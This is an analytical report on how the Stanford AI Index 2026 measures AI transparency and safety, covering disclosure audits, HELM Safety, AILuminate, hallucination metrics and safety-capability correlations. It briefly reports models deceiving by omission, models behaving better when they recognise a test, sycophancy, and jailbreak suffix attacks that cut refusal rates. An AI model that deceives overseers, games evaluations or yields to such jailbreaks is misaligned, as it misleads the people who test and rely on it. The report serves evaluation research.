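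Some developers also avoid reporting results that would make them look bad. One interviewee said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said their company considered bias to a reasonable extent but played it down in the current political climate. The same motive could apply to the hacking or jailbreak tests in the Index's table, though neither statement is about them.

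Developers do sometimes disclose embarrassing findings. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on cases in which the model deceived by omission, including by leaving out concerning information about Anthropic. A company that wants a reputation for taking safety seriously may benefit from publishing such cases.

A developer can be open in this way and still avoid comparison with its competitors, because results from safety tests that nobody else runs can show its own model's faults without showing that a competitor's model is safer. There is no direct evidence that developers choose their tests for this reason. They may see no benefit in adopting a competitor's test, since a shared safety benchmark is useful only once several companies report it.

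Commercial interests and legal risk are a better explanation than technical problems for why only four companies published risk results at release. Among companies that do publish, worn-out tests and the lack of any reward for coordination probably explain more of the mismatch between their results.

### How much of the fall in transparency is real

The AI Index's 2026 chapter lists "AI companies grew less transparent this year" as one of its eight highlights. It bases this on the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding, so some accounts give 41). Much of that fall occurred because the researchers scored a different set of companies.

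Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that, of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven scored lower in 2025 and two scored higher.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
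| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The average for these nine fell by about 6 points, while the published average fell by about 17. The other 11 points come from companies leaving and joining. The five companies that left after 2024 had scored above average, and without them the 2024 average would have been 55.3 instead of 57.9. The four that joined in 2025 (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, which lowered the 2025 average from 49.2 to 40.7.

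Even the 6-point fall compares scores on largely different questions. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. A company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points. The Index's highlight omits the new criteria, which Stanford University (2025) mentions when it reports the fall.

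The researchers also changed how they gathered information. In 2023 they searched public documents themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which produced much of the rise to 58. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, so the researchers prepared the other six. A company's score depends partly on how much it cooperates, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

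This drop in cooperation is one of several signs of declining openness. Meta submitted a report in both years and still lost about half its score. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Some important companies became more secretive, but the published averages greatly exaggerate the change among the companies scored both times. The researchers could measure that change by scoring the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 questions.

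### Social-impact tests by developers and outsiders

Reuel and colleagues also examined a much larger set of documents than either the AI Index or the transparency index. They collected 186 reports that developers published at a model's release and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

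Their scale measures how much detail a report gives, regardless of how good the results are. A developer that says nothing gets 0, one that writes "we check for bias" gets 1, one that gives a score on a named bias benchmark gets 2, and one that also explains its method well enough for readers to understand the result gets 3. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

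The two averages measure somewhat different things. The researchers found third-party studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a study that ignored bias wouldn't appear among the bias evaluations. They included developers' reports whether or not the reports mentioned the subject, and many scored zero. The developers' average therefore reflects both how often they report on a subject and how well they do it, while the third-party average mostly reflects the quality of the evaluations found.

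The study supports the Index's view that developers' reporting is sparse and finds a decline over a longer period. Meta, for example, gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but only vague statements for its most recent release. The quarterly average across all seven subjects fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 0.66 in the third. Those quarters included 22 and 11 models respectively, so a few detailed reports can change the average considerably.

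Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute because those mostly cover subjects outside the study's seven categories, like biosecurity. The study therefore gives little information about tests for dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

### Grades for companies' safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers those risks, but it relies on expert judgement. Seven volunteer reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and it openly uses the grades to pressure companies.

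Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The lowest grades were for "existential safety", which concerns risks to humanity as a whole. No company got more than a D+ in that category, and six of the nine got an F.

These grades cover much more than disclosure, including military contracts and whether companies had kept their safety promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that the largest companies had weakened their commitments. A company could publish every benchmark on the Index's list and still get a poor grade for breaking a promise.

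The reviewers ranked OpenAI first on testing, partly because it had a broader set of evaluations than its competitors. The grades came out several months after the reporting table and don't concern GPT-5.2 alone, but they are further evidence that a developer can test a lot and still have a nearly empty column in the table.

The scores for companies that appear in several of these audits show how much depends on the subject.

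| Company | Ticks in the AI Index, 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 (0–100) | Detail on social impact (0–3) | Future of Life Institute, 2026 (0–4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 46 | 0.51 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 35 | 0.74 | 2.28 |
| Google | 0 | 41 | 1.30 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0 | 31 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 32 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 1 | 18 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 0 | 14 | – | 0.65 |

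Anthropic leads three of the columns but ranks second from last on social impact, where it scored zero for environmental costs and for the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Google has the highest social-impact score but no ticks. The social-impact scores are averages over several years of releases, so older reports also count towards them.

Like the Index, all three audits find that safety disclosure is patchy. None of them counts how many developers report the same safety benchmarks, so they support the Index's more specific claim only indirectly.

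They also show that outside attention can get companies to disclose more. Requests for transparency reports in 2024 produced much new information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in the previous edition of its index. But cooperation with the transparency index fell a year after the 2024 requests, which suggests that such gains may not last while disclosure is voluntary.

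### What new laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law doesn't name any benchmarks, so each company can still choose its own tests. It could therefore lead more companies to publish risk results without adding any entries to the Index's table.

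SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These reports could give the Index a source that doesn't depend on press interest. But they could not replace the existing databases, because the law covers only a narrow class of serious incidents and the state will publish the information in anonymised summaries.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, which seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had fully signed by late 2025. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report to the EU's AI Office. They don't have to publish most of this information, though the code encourages them to consider whether they can. The Act does require a public summary of training data, but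 that summary doesn't cover safety test results.

Signatories scored 11 points higher on average than non-signatories, but little of that gap can be due to the code, because it came out while the researchers were scoring. Wan and colleagues do see signs that the code affects what companies write. Google, for example, added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code, to its safety framework. Companies that assess the same list of risks may eventually find it easier to agree on tests. The AI Office could also compare the confidential reports it receives, but the public would not see the comparison.

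Illinois's audit law brings in outside auditors, who could check whether a developer's claims are true. Whether audits make developers comparable depends on the standard the auditors apply. If they check each developer against its own safety plan, two developers could both pass with different tests and very different levels of risk.

Reuel and colleagues recommend standard reporting templates, along with legal protection for developers that disclose problems in good faith. A template could, for instance, require developers to state how many attempts the attacker had for each jailbreak result and whether the product's usual safeguards were on. That would make in-house results easier to interpret, but developers could still test their models on different questions.

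In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. Readers could compare how the two developers' models behaved on the same test, and neither company had to publish all its test questions. But the exercise was voluntary and covered only two companies. Each company had also designed its tests itself, probably with its own models' known weaknesses in mind, so a result could favour one developer for reasons unrelated to safety. A regular exchange among all the leading developers, with an outside body choosing the tests, would come closer to the common standard that the Index calls for.

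## What the republished safety scores measure

Because developers rarely report the same safety tests, the Index republishes scores from organisations that run one test on many models. These scores are easier to compare than developers' own results, since every model gets the same questions and marking. But they are weaker evidence about safety than the chapter's highlights suggest. The best-known test no longer distinguishes between the leading models, and one "hallucination rate" can rise when a model learns more. Most of the evidence for a conflict between safety, fairness and privacy comes from studies of other kinds of AI.

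### The five tests in HELM Safety

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is software from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) that runs many benchmarks on many models in the same way. HELM Safety combines five existing safety tests. The paper *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) described the tests and gave the first results, for 24 models.

| Test | What the model faces | Items | What earns a high score |
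|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Questions that invite a stereotype | 58,492 | Choosing the unbiased answer |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt requests, such as how to make a bomb | 100 | Responding safely |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, such as for a phishing email | 321 | Responding safely |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Attacks from past conversations between red teamers and AI models | 38,961 | Responding safely |
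| XSTest | Harmful prompts mixed with harmless ones that sound bad, such as how to "kill" a computer process | 450 | Refusing the harmful ones and helping with the rest |

BBQ's questions have fixed answers, so a program can score the responses. For the other four tests, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each rate the response, and the score is the mean of their ratings. The five test scores run from 0 to 1 and count equally in the final average.

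Suitable judges were hard to find, because a model trained to avoid harmful content may also refuse to grade it. Kaiyom and colleagues gave several candidates one weak model's answers to HarmBench. GPT-4o graded all of them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73%. Both judges they chose were also among the 24 models tested, so each helped grade its own answers. Using two judges limits any favouritism but doesn't rule it out.

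### A ceiling for the best models

Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and that leading models are "converging on a safety ceiling". In its chart, 17 of the 21 models from 2025 score at least 0.90, as do 8 of the 16 from 2024. The chart is less useful for measuring progress since 2023, because comparisons between years depend heavily on which models it includes. It has only two models from 2023, which scored 0.85 and 0.87, and the weakest model from 2024 scored 0.63.

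*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the top-performing models. Stanford AIMS, a lab that publishes HELM's results item by item, marks four of the five tests as saturated in its entries on *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team*.

Kaiyom and colleagues had already warned of "potential saturation" when they launched HELM Safety. They wrote that the benchmark can't establish that any model is safe, because it doesn't cover every risk, or any one risk in depth. Some models failed even on obvious cases. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote an email persuading strangers to send money, while acknowledging that the request might be unethical.

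Even if the best models score near the ceiling, other well-known models may be less safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) breaks down six models' average scores by test. The table below shows HarmBench separately from the other four tests and adds each model's score on AIR-Bench, another safety benchmark, from the institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025).

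| Model | HELM Safety average | HarmBench alone | Average of the other four tests | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The six models score almost the same on the other four tests. HarmBench accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4, but it makes up only a fifth of the average, so a difference of 0.58 on HarmBench shrinks to 0.14 in the average. A reader who sees only Grok-4's average of 0.84 can't tell how badly it did on HarmBench.

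Grok-4 received its 0.40 score without any jailbreak. According to Stanford AIMS, HELM sends the HarmBench requests unmodified, whereas the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to them. HELM Safety therefore mostly tests whether a model refuses direct harmful requests, which is the easier part of HarmBench.

AnthropicRedTeam contains attacks, but they are old. HELM reuses transcripts of earlier conversations, so nobody adapts the attacks to the model being tested. A new model may score well because it resists attacks in general, or because these attacks no longer work on any model.

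### Why AIR-Bench matters

AIR-Bench tests models on risks drawn from government regulations and company policies. Its scores for the six models run from 0.40 to 0.93, a range nearly four times as wide as HELM Safety's. The two benchmarks rank the models in almost the same order, and each model's AIR-Bench score is within 0.09 of its HarmBench score. Six models are too few to prove much, but the close match suggests that the wide differences on HarmBench are real and are obscured by averaging in HELM Safety.

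Reuel used both benchmarks in the 2025 edition, but the 2026 section on safety benchmarks leaves out AIR-Bench without explanation. Scores for recent models were available by November 2025, so a lack of data can't be the reason. The staff dropped AIR-Bench, which still separated leading models, and kept a benchmark they describe as reaching a ceiling.

If the chapter had shown AIR-Bench next to HELM Safety, readers would have seen that scores near the maximum were specific to HELM Safety, and that some leading developers' models scored far lower on AIR-Bench. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) also reports a wide spread on a third test, with average safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2%, although Contreras works for the company that makes the test.

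According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and CRFM will add no new evaluations to HELM's leaderboards. The next edition of the Index can't use those leaderboards to track newer models, so it will need other sources. The software is open source, so the Index staff could run the tests themselves.

### What the AILuminate grades cover

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, tests how AI systems respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and child exploitation. It gives each system one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons, which is also known for benchmarks of AI performance, released version 1.0 on 4 December 2024, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported.

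An earlier, much narrower version covered only one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and had tests for only seven of its 13 hazard categories, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024). *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the benchmark's makers found problems that could have given people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0, and found many more problems over the following months.

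*AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists co-authors employed by Meta, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, all of which build AI models. Percy Liang is an author of both *AILuminate* and HELM Safety, so the Index's two main safety benchmarks aren't entirely independent.

In the 2026 chapter's highlights, Stanford HAI says that "several frontier models" received "Very Good" or "Good" ratings. The models it names as "Very Good" are Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, tested with external safety filters, and Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE and Phi 4, tested without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, nearly two years before this edition was published. None of these models was at the frontier by April 2026, so the grades don't measure how safe the leading models were at that time.

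Stanford HAI acknowledges that the filters make the two groups hard to compare. A grade from a test with filters on describes the whole product, since the filter may block a dangerous answer that the model would otherwise give. That grade is useful to a company buying the product, but someone who downloads a model and runs it without the filter doesn't get the same protection.

### Scores under attack

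The chapter also reports a trial in which MLCommons tested each model under ordinary conditions and then with jailbreak prompts. The trial used a test version of the benchmark, and MLCommons identified the models only by number. Stanford HAI's highlight says that safety fell "across all models tested", but the text beside the chart says that "nearly every system's score drops", which leaves room for an exception.

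Because the jailbroken models are unnamed, readers can't tell whether they are the ones that received good grades, how new they are or which developers have the best defences. The highlight reports the two results in consecutive sentences, so readers could easily assume that the jailbreaks worked on the "frontier models" mentioned in the first.

Kaiyom and colleagues ran a similar comparison with named models. They modified the HarmBench requests by adding strings of text that look like nonsense to people but can make a model comply. The scores of nine models fell by an average of 25.9%.

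| Model | Plain requests | Requests with the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | −10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 | −33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 | −10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 | −56% |

GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4o mini on plain requests but worse under jailbreak attacks. A buyer who expected attacks but relied on the scores for plain requests would have chosen GPT-4 Turbo, the wrong model for that use. Both models are now old, but the example shows why it matters to name the models being scored. Jailbreaks can be expected to lower scores, so the useful information is how much they lower each model's score.

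Even a good score under attack has limits, because the testers choose the attacks in advance. A real attacker can keep trying new ones until one works.

### A hallucination chart with a new test behind it

The Index also republishes results from two tests of hallucination, the tendency of models to state false information as if it were true. In the Hughes leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, a model summarises a document and a second model checks whether the summary contains anything the document doesn't support. The 15 best models in the 2025 edition had hallucination rates of 1.3% to 2.9%. In the 2026 edition, the best 15 had rates of 1.8% to 5.4%.

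Models look worse in the second chart than in the first. Stanford HAI cautions only that the later results "reflect a different set of models", which is unlikely to be the full explanation. All 15 models in the first chart had rates of 2.9% or less, but only one model in the second chart did. If the older models had kept their scores and their places on the leaderboard, they would fill nearly all of the second chart, but none of them appears in it.

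The test itself probably changed. Vectara has introduced a new leaderboard that uses more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000 and gives the models slightly different instructions. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still used version 2.1 of the checking model, but the Index's 2026 chart is labeled "HHEM-2.3". DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a third-party description, links version 2.3 to the larger collection, which has articles of up to 24,000 words.

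The 2026 text still describes the documents as CNN and Daily Mail articles, like the 2025 text. If the staff took their figures from the new leaderboard, as the label suggests, that description is out of date and the two charts aren't comparable. The higher rates would then reflect a harder test and wouldn't show that models had become less accurate.

A model's measured hallucination rate also depends on the judge. Mistral Small has a rate of 5.1% in the Index's chart, but the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which uses a different judge, reports 17.0%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates are 4.1% and 16.4%. The two tests also use different tasks, so neither figure is the model's true rate.

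### How a well-informed model can hallucinate 95% of the time

The other test, AA-Omniscience, asks 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its makers at the company Artificial Analysis give models no search tools and tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 models. Many readers will take this to mean that the worst model gets 94% of its answers wrong, but the rate measures something else. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as follows:

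**hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + refusals)**

This formula excludes correct answers. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 38 wrong and declines to answer 2. Its hallucination rate is 38 ÷ 40, or 95%, although it got only 38% of the questions wrong. If model B answers far fewer questions correctly but declines to answer most of the rest, its hallucination rate is lower.

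| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong | 38 | 20 |
| Declined | 2 | 70 |
| Hallucination rate | 95% | 22% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 39% | 67% |

Model B would tie for first place in the Index's chart, even though two-thirds of the answers it gives are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku is a milder, real example. It has the second-lowest rate in the chart, 26%, but Jackson and colleagues found that it answered just 16% of questions correctly. By the formula, it answered about 22% incorrectly, so it gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

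Stanford HAI writes that a lower hallucination rate implies that a model is "more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure", but it implies only the second. Suppose model A had earlier answered 40 questions correctly, got 38 wrong and declined 22, for a rate of 63%. It then learned the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline. Its rate rises to 95%, even though it makes no new mistakes.

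The rate does measure something relevant to safety, which is how often a model bluffs when it doesn't know. It just needs to appear next to accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score, the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If *A* is accuracy and *H* is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then:

**Omniscience Index = 100 × [*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)]**

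Model A scores 22 and model B scores −10. The combined score is better for choosing a model that will give useful answers. It is less suitable for tracking honesty about uncertainty, because it goes up when a model learns more facts, even if the model bluffs as often as before. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

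Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write and filter the questions, and checked them against leading models to keep the test difficult. The results don't measure how often a chatbot invents things in everyday use, where many questions are easier and the chatbot may be able to search the web.

### Two tests in one highlight

The second highlight of the 2026 chapter says that AI models "struggle to tell the difference between knowledge and belief". It then gives the 22% to 94% range from AA-Omniscience, immediately followed by figures from KaBLE, a different benchmark that tested different models. A reader would naturally conclude that all the figures come from one benchmark.

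KaBLE tests whether a model can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. For example, a user says they believe a false statement, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief. A model that says no, or corrects the statement without answering, gets it wrong.

GPT-4o scored 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when the user held a false belief. DeepSeek R1's score fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did much better when someone else held the false belief, with newer models scoring 95%, compared with 62.6% when the user held it.

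This weakness could matter when a chatbot talks with a patient who has a mistaken belief about an illness. But it is nearly the opposite of hallucination, since a model can fail by correcting a falsehood too readily. AA-Omniscience penalises false statements about the world, while KaBLE can penalise a model that has the facts right but misreads the question. Merging the two benchmarks into one highlight makes both harder to understand.

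### Whether safety scores follow capability

A safety benchmark can also fail by measuring general ability instead of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested many safety benchmarks for this problem. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and collected their results on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had the same average and spread, then combined them into one capability score per model:

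**capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂**

Here *z* is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and *w* is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard method, sets the weights so that the combined scores differ as much as possible between models. This single combined score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the more capable model always scores as safer, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the more capable model always scores as less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

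| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear context | Stereotypes, when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous context | Stereotypes, when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
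| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks examined closely followed models' capability. The Index has used some of these benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, the responsible-AI test that most developers reported in the 2024 table. A good TruthfulQA score showed little that a general knowledge test wouldn't have shown, so the test's removal in 2025 was a smaller loss than it seemed.

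The tests the Index now uses mostly do better, since neither jailbreak scores nor scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions rose with capability. BBQ's clear-context questions are a problem, however, because HELM Safety's main BBQ score is overall accuracy, which seems to pool both kinds of question. Part of any gain could come from better reading comprehension rather than less bias. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results from the clear-context questions as a measure of safety.

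The six newer models' results are consistent with this, at least on HarmBench. Grok 4 scored lowest on it, but Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 tied with GPT-5 for the highest accuracy of all the models on AA-Omniscience. They also found that larger models answer more factual questions correctly but don't consistently hallucinate less. Refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance both seem to depend on more than general ability.

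One objection to the safetywashing argument is that a benchmark's scores can rise with capability and still measure something people care about. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They advise safety researchers to leave such problems to ordinary progress and work on those that remain or get worse as models improve.

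The objection doesn't help the Index much, because its central claim is that responsible AI isn't keeping pace with capability. Testing that claim requires a measure that can move separately from capability. If the chapter relied on benchmarks like TruthfulQA, safety would appear to keep pace simply because capability had improved.

The correlations were calculated across 26 models, from tiny ones to some of the larger open models of early 2024, and a pattern across such a wide range may not hold among today's leading models. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. A test with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

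None of these analyses would detect a model that recognises a safety test and behaves better than usual. Many HELM Safety prompts have been public for years, which makes them easy to recognise. Anthropic checks how Claude behaves when it recognises a test, but the Index publishes its HELM Safety and AILuminate results without such a check.

### Do safety, fairness and privacy conflict?

In the chapter's last highlight, Stanford HAI presents safety, fairness and privacy as conflicting, and says that training techniques meant to improve one "consistently degraded others". It bases this on studies by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), Cecchini and colleagues (2024) and Wasif and colleagues (2025), which it summarises as follows.

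| Study | Systems | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kemmerzell and Schreiner | Image classifiers trained on four sets of faces | Adding noise to protect privacy reduced fairness and explainability, and cut accuracy by up to 33 points |
| Cecchini and colleagues | 11 language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 led on robustness (0.91) and accuracy (0.67); Llama 2 7B led on avoiding toxic output (0.98) |
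| Wasif and colleagues | Models that several institutions train together without sharing their data | Stronger privacy cut accuracy on Alzheimer's scans by 14.8 points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data |

There is fairly good evidence that privacy and fairness conflict in the settings studied. The usual privacy technique adds random noise during training so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was included. A small hospital has too few scans to offset that noise, so its patients get worse results than patients at a hospital with thousands of scans.

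"Consistently" is too strong even here. Wasif and colleagues also tried two methods that protect data with encryption, which kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. An institution with enough computing power could therefore avoid much of the conflict. Kemmerzell and Schreiner found that training on more varied images made their classifiers more robust, more accurate and easier to explain, with only small losses in privacy and fairness.

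The evidence about safety is much weaker. Only Cecchini and colleagues measured anything close to the safety of a chatbot, and they compared finished models from different developers. Llama 2 7B may avoid toxic output because Meta put more work into preventing it, and it may be less accurate because it is a small model. To show a trade-off, researchers would have to make one model safer and see what else changed. The chapter's overview nevertheless refers to "gains in safety reducing accuracy".

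Stanford HAI concedes that the three studies cover specific tasks, not general-purpose systems. Two of them didn't test chatbots, and the language models Stanford HAI names from the third are several generations old. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether making a current frontier model safer would make it less fair or less private.

The HELM Safety scores are a little more relevant, and they show no such conflict. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on HarmBench and Grok-4 scored 0.40, but both scored 0.97 on XSTest, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests. GPT-5 also scored slightly higher on BBQ, a test of bias, by 0.97 to 0.94. A model can apparently refuse far more harmful requests without becoming noticeably more biased or less willing to help. XSTest is saturated, though, so a harder test might show that safer models do refuse more harmless requests. None of HELM's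 five tests measures privacy.

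## What these indicators can show about progress in safety

Progress in safety can mean more effort, better methods or lower risk from AI. These don't always go together. A company can hire a large safety team that finds nothing useful, or find a useful method while its models become dangerous in new ways. The Index has plenty of evidence about effort, a little about methods and almost none about whether the risk has fallen.

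### Effort, methods and risk

| Indicator | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI papers | Effort by researchers | Whether the methods work and whether developers use them |
| Company policies and government institutes | Effort by organizations | Whether any AI system behaves differently as a result |
| Reporting table and transparency index | Willingness to disclose | How safe the models are |
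| HELM Safety and AILuminate | Behaviour on fixed prompts | Behaviour on other prompts, and the harm done when safeguards fail |
| Incident counts | Some of the harm that has occurred | Harm nobody reported, and harm that hasn't happened yet |

Growth is clearest in the effort put into safety. Stanford HAI describes safety as the part of responsible AI whose institutions have grown fastest, and points to new institutes, evaluation frameworks and benchmarks. But more effort doesn't always bring better results. In the McKinsey survey, more businesses had a responsible-AI policy in the second year, yet the share of organizations that rated their response to incidents as good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%. If only organizations with incidents answered, these percentages come from about 61 firms in the first year and about 40 in the second. The fall is larger than chance would usually produce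 in samples of that size, though some firms may have judged themselves more strictly in the second year.

The second survey added autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems to its list of risks, which is the closest it comes to covering loss of control. Among respondents, 44% considered this risk relevant and 29% were actively working to reduce it. That gap was the widest for any of the 15 risks. The survey doesn't show whether that work has any effect.

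A rise in HELM Safety scores could come from a better training method, wider use of an old one, or training on prompts that have been public for years. Isolating the effect of a method requires experiments that change only the method. The chapter describes two such studies in detail, both in its part on trade-offs, but neither tested a way of making chatbots or AI agents safer.

### How scores can improve while risk grows

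Construct validity is the degree to which a number measures the thing it is named after. A refusal test is a valid measure of how often a model refuses the requests on the test. It is a much weaker measure of safety, because harm also depends on what the model can do when it fails to refuse. For deliberate misuse, a simple version is:

**expected harm = harmful attempts × share that succeed × harm per success**

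A safety benchmark estimates only the second of these three quantities, and only for its own prompts. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and its successor complies with 2%, so the score rises from 0.90 to 0.98. If the successor's help is ten times as harmful and people make the same number of attempts, expected harm doubles.

A determined attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

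The Index has some evidence that harm per success could be growing, but this evidence is in the chapter on capability. As an example of AI's growing abilities, Lynch (2026) writes in *Inside the AI Index*, HAI's accompanying summary, that AI agents solved 93% of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024. A failure to refuse a hacking request therefore matters more now than it did in 2024. That doesn't necessarily mean the danger has grown sixfold, because defenders can use the same skills.

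Incident counts lack a measure of use, and they are also least informative about rare disasters. If a type of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the risk triples to 3% a year, that chance is still 74%. Ten years without such an entry in a database would therefore do little to distinguish the two levels of risk.

Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Elham Tabassi, a member of the Index's steering committee, raised related problems at a Brookings Institution event on the Index. She said that people developed the usual evaluation methods for physical things, which stay the same and behave predictably. AI systems may not, and some behave differently when they recognise a test. She also worried about chains of AI agents, in which each agent works on the previous one's output and errors accumulate. If five agents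 in a row are each right 95% of the time, and one error spoils the result, the chain succeeds only 77% of the time, which a test of one agent on one task wouldn't reveal.

The Index doesn't measure the remaining risk, and it would be unfair to fault the individual charts for this, since nobody has a reliable way to measure it. But Stanford HAI also claims that responsible AI isn't keeping pace with capability, and readers will probably take this as a statement about danger. The indicators support a narrower claim, that developers disclose comparable safety results less often than comparable capability results.

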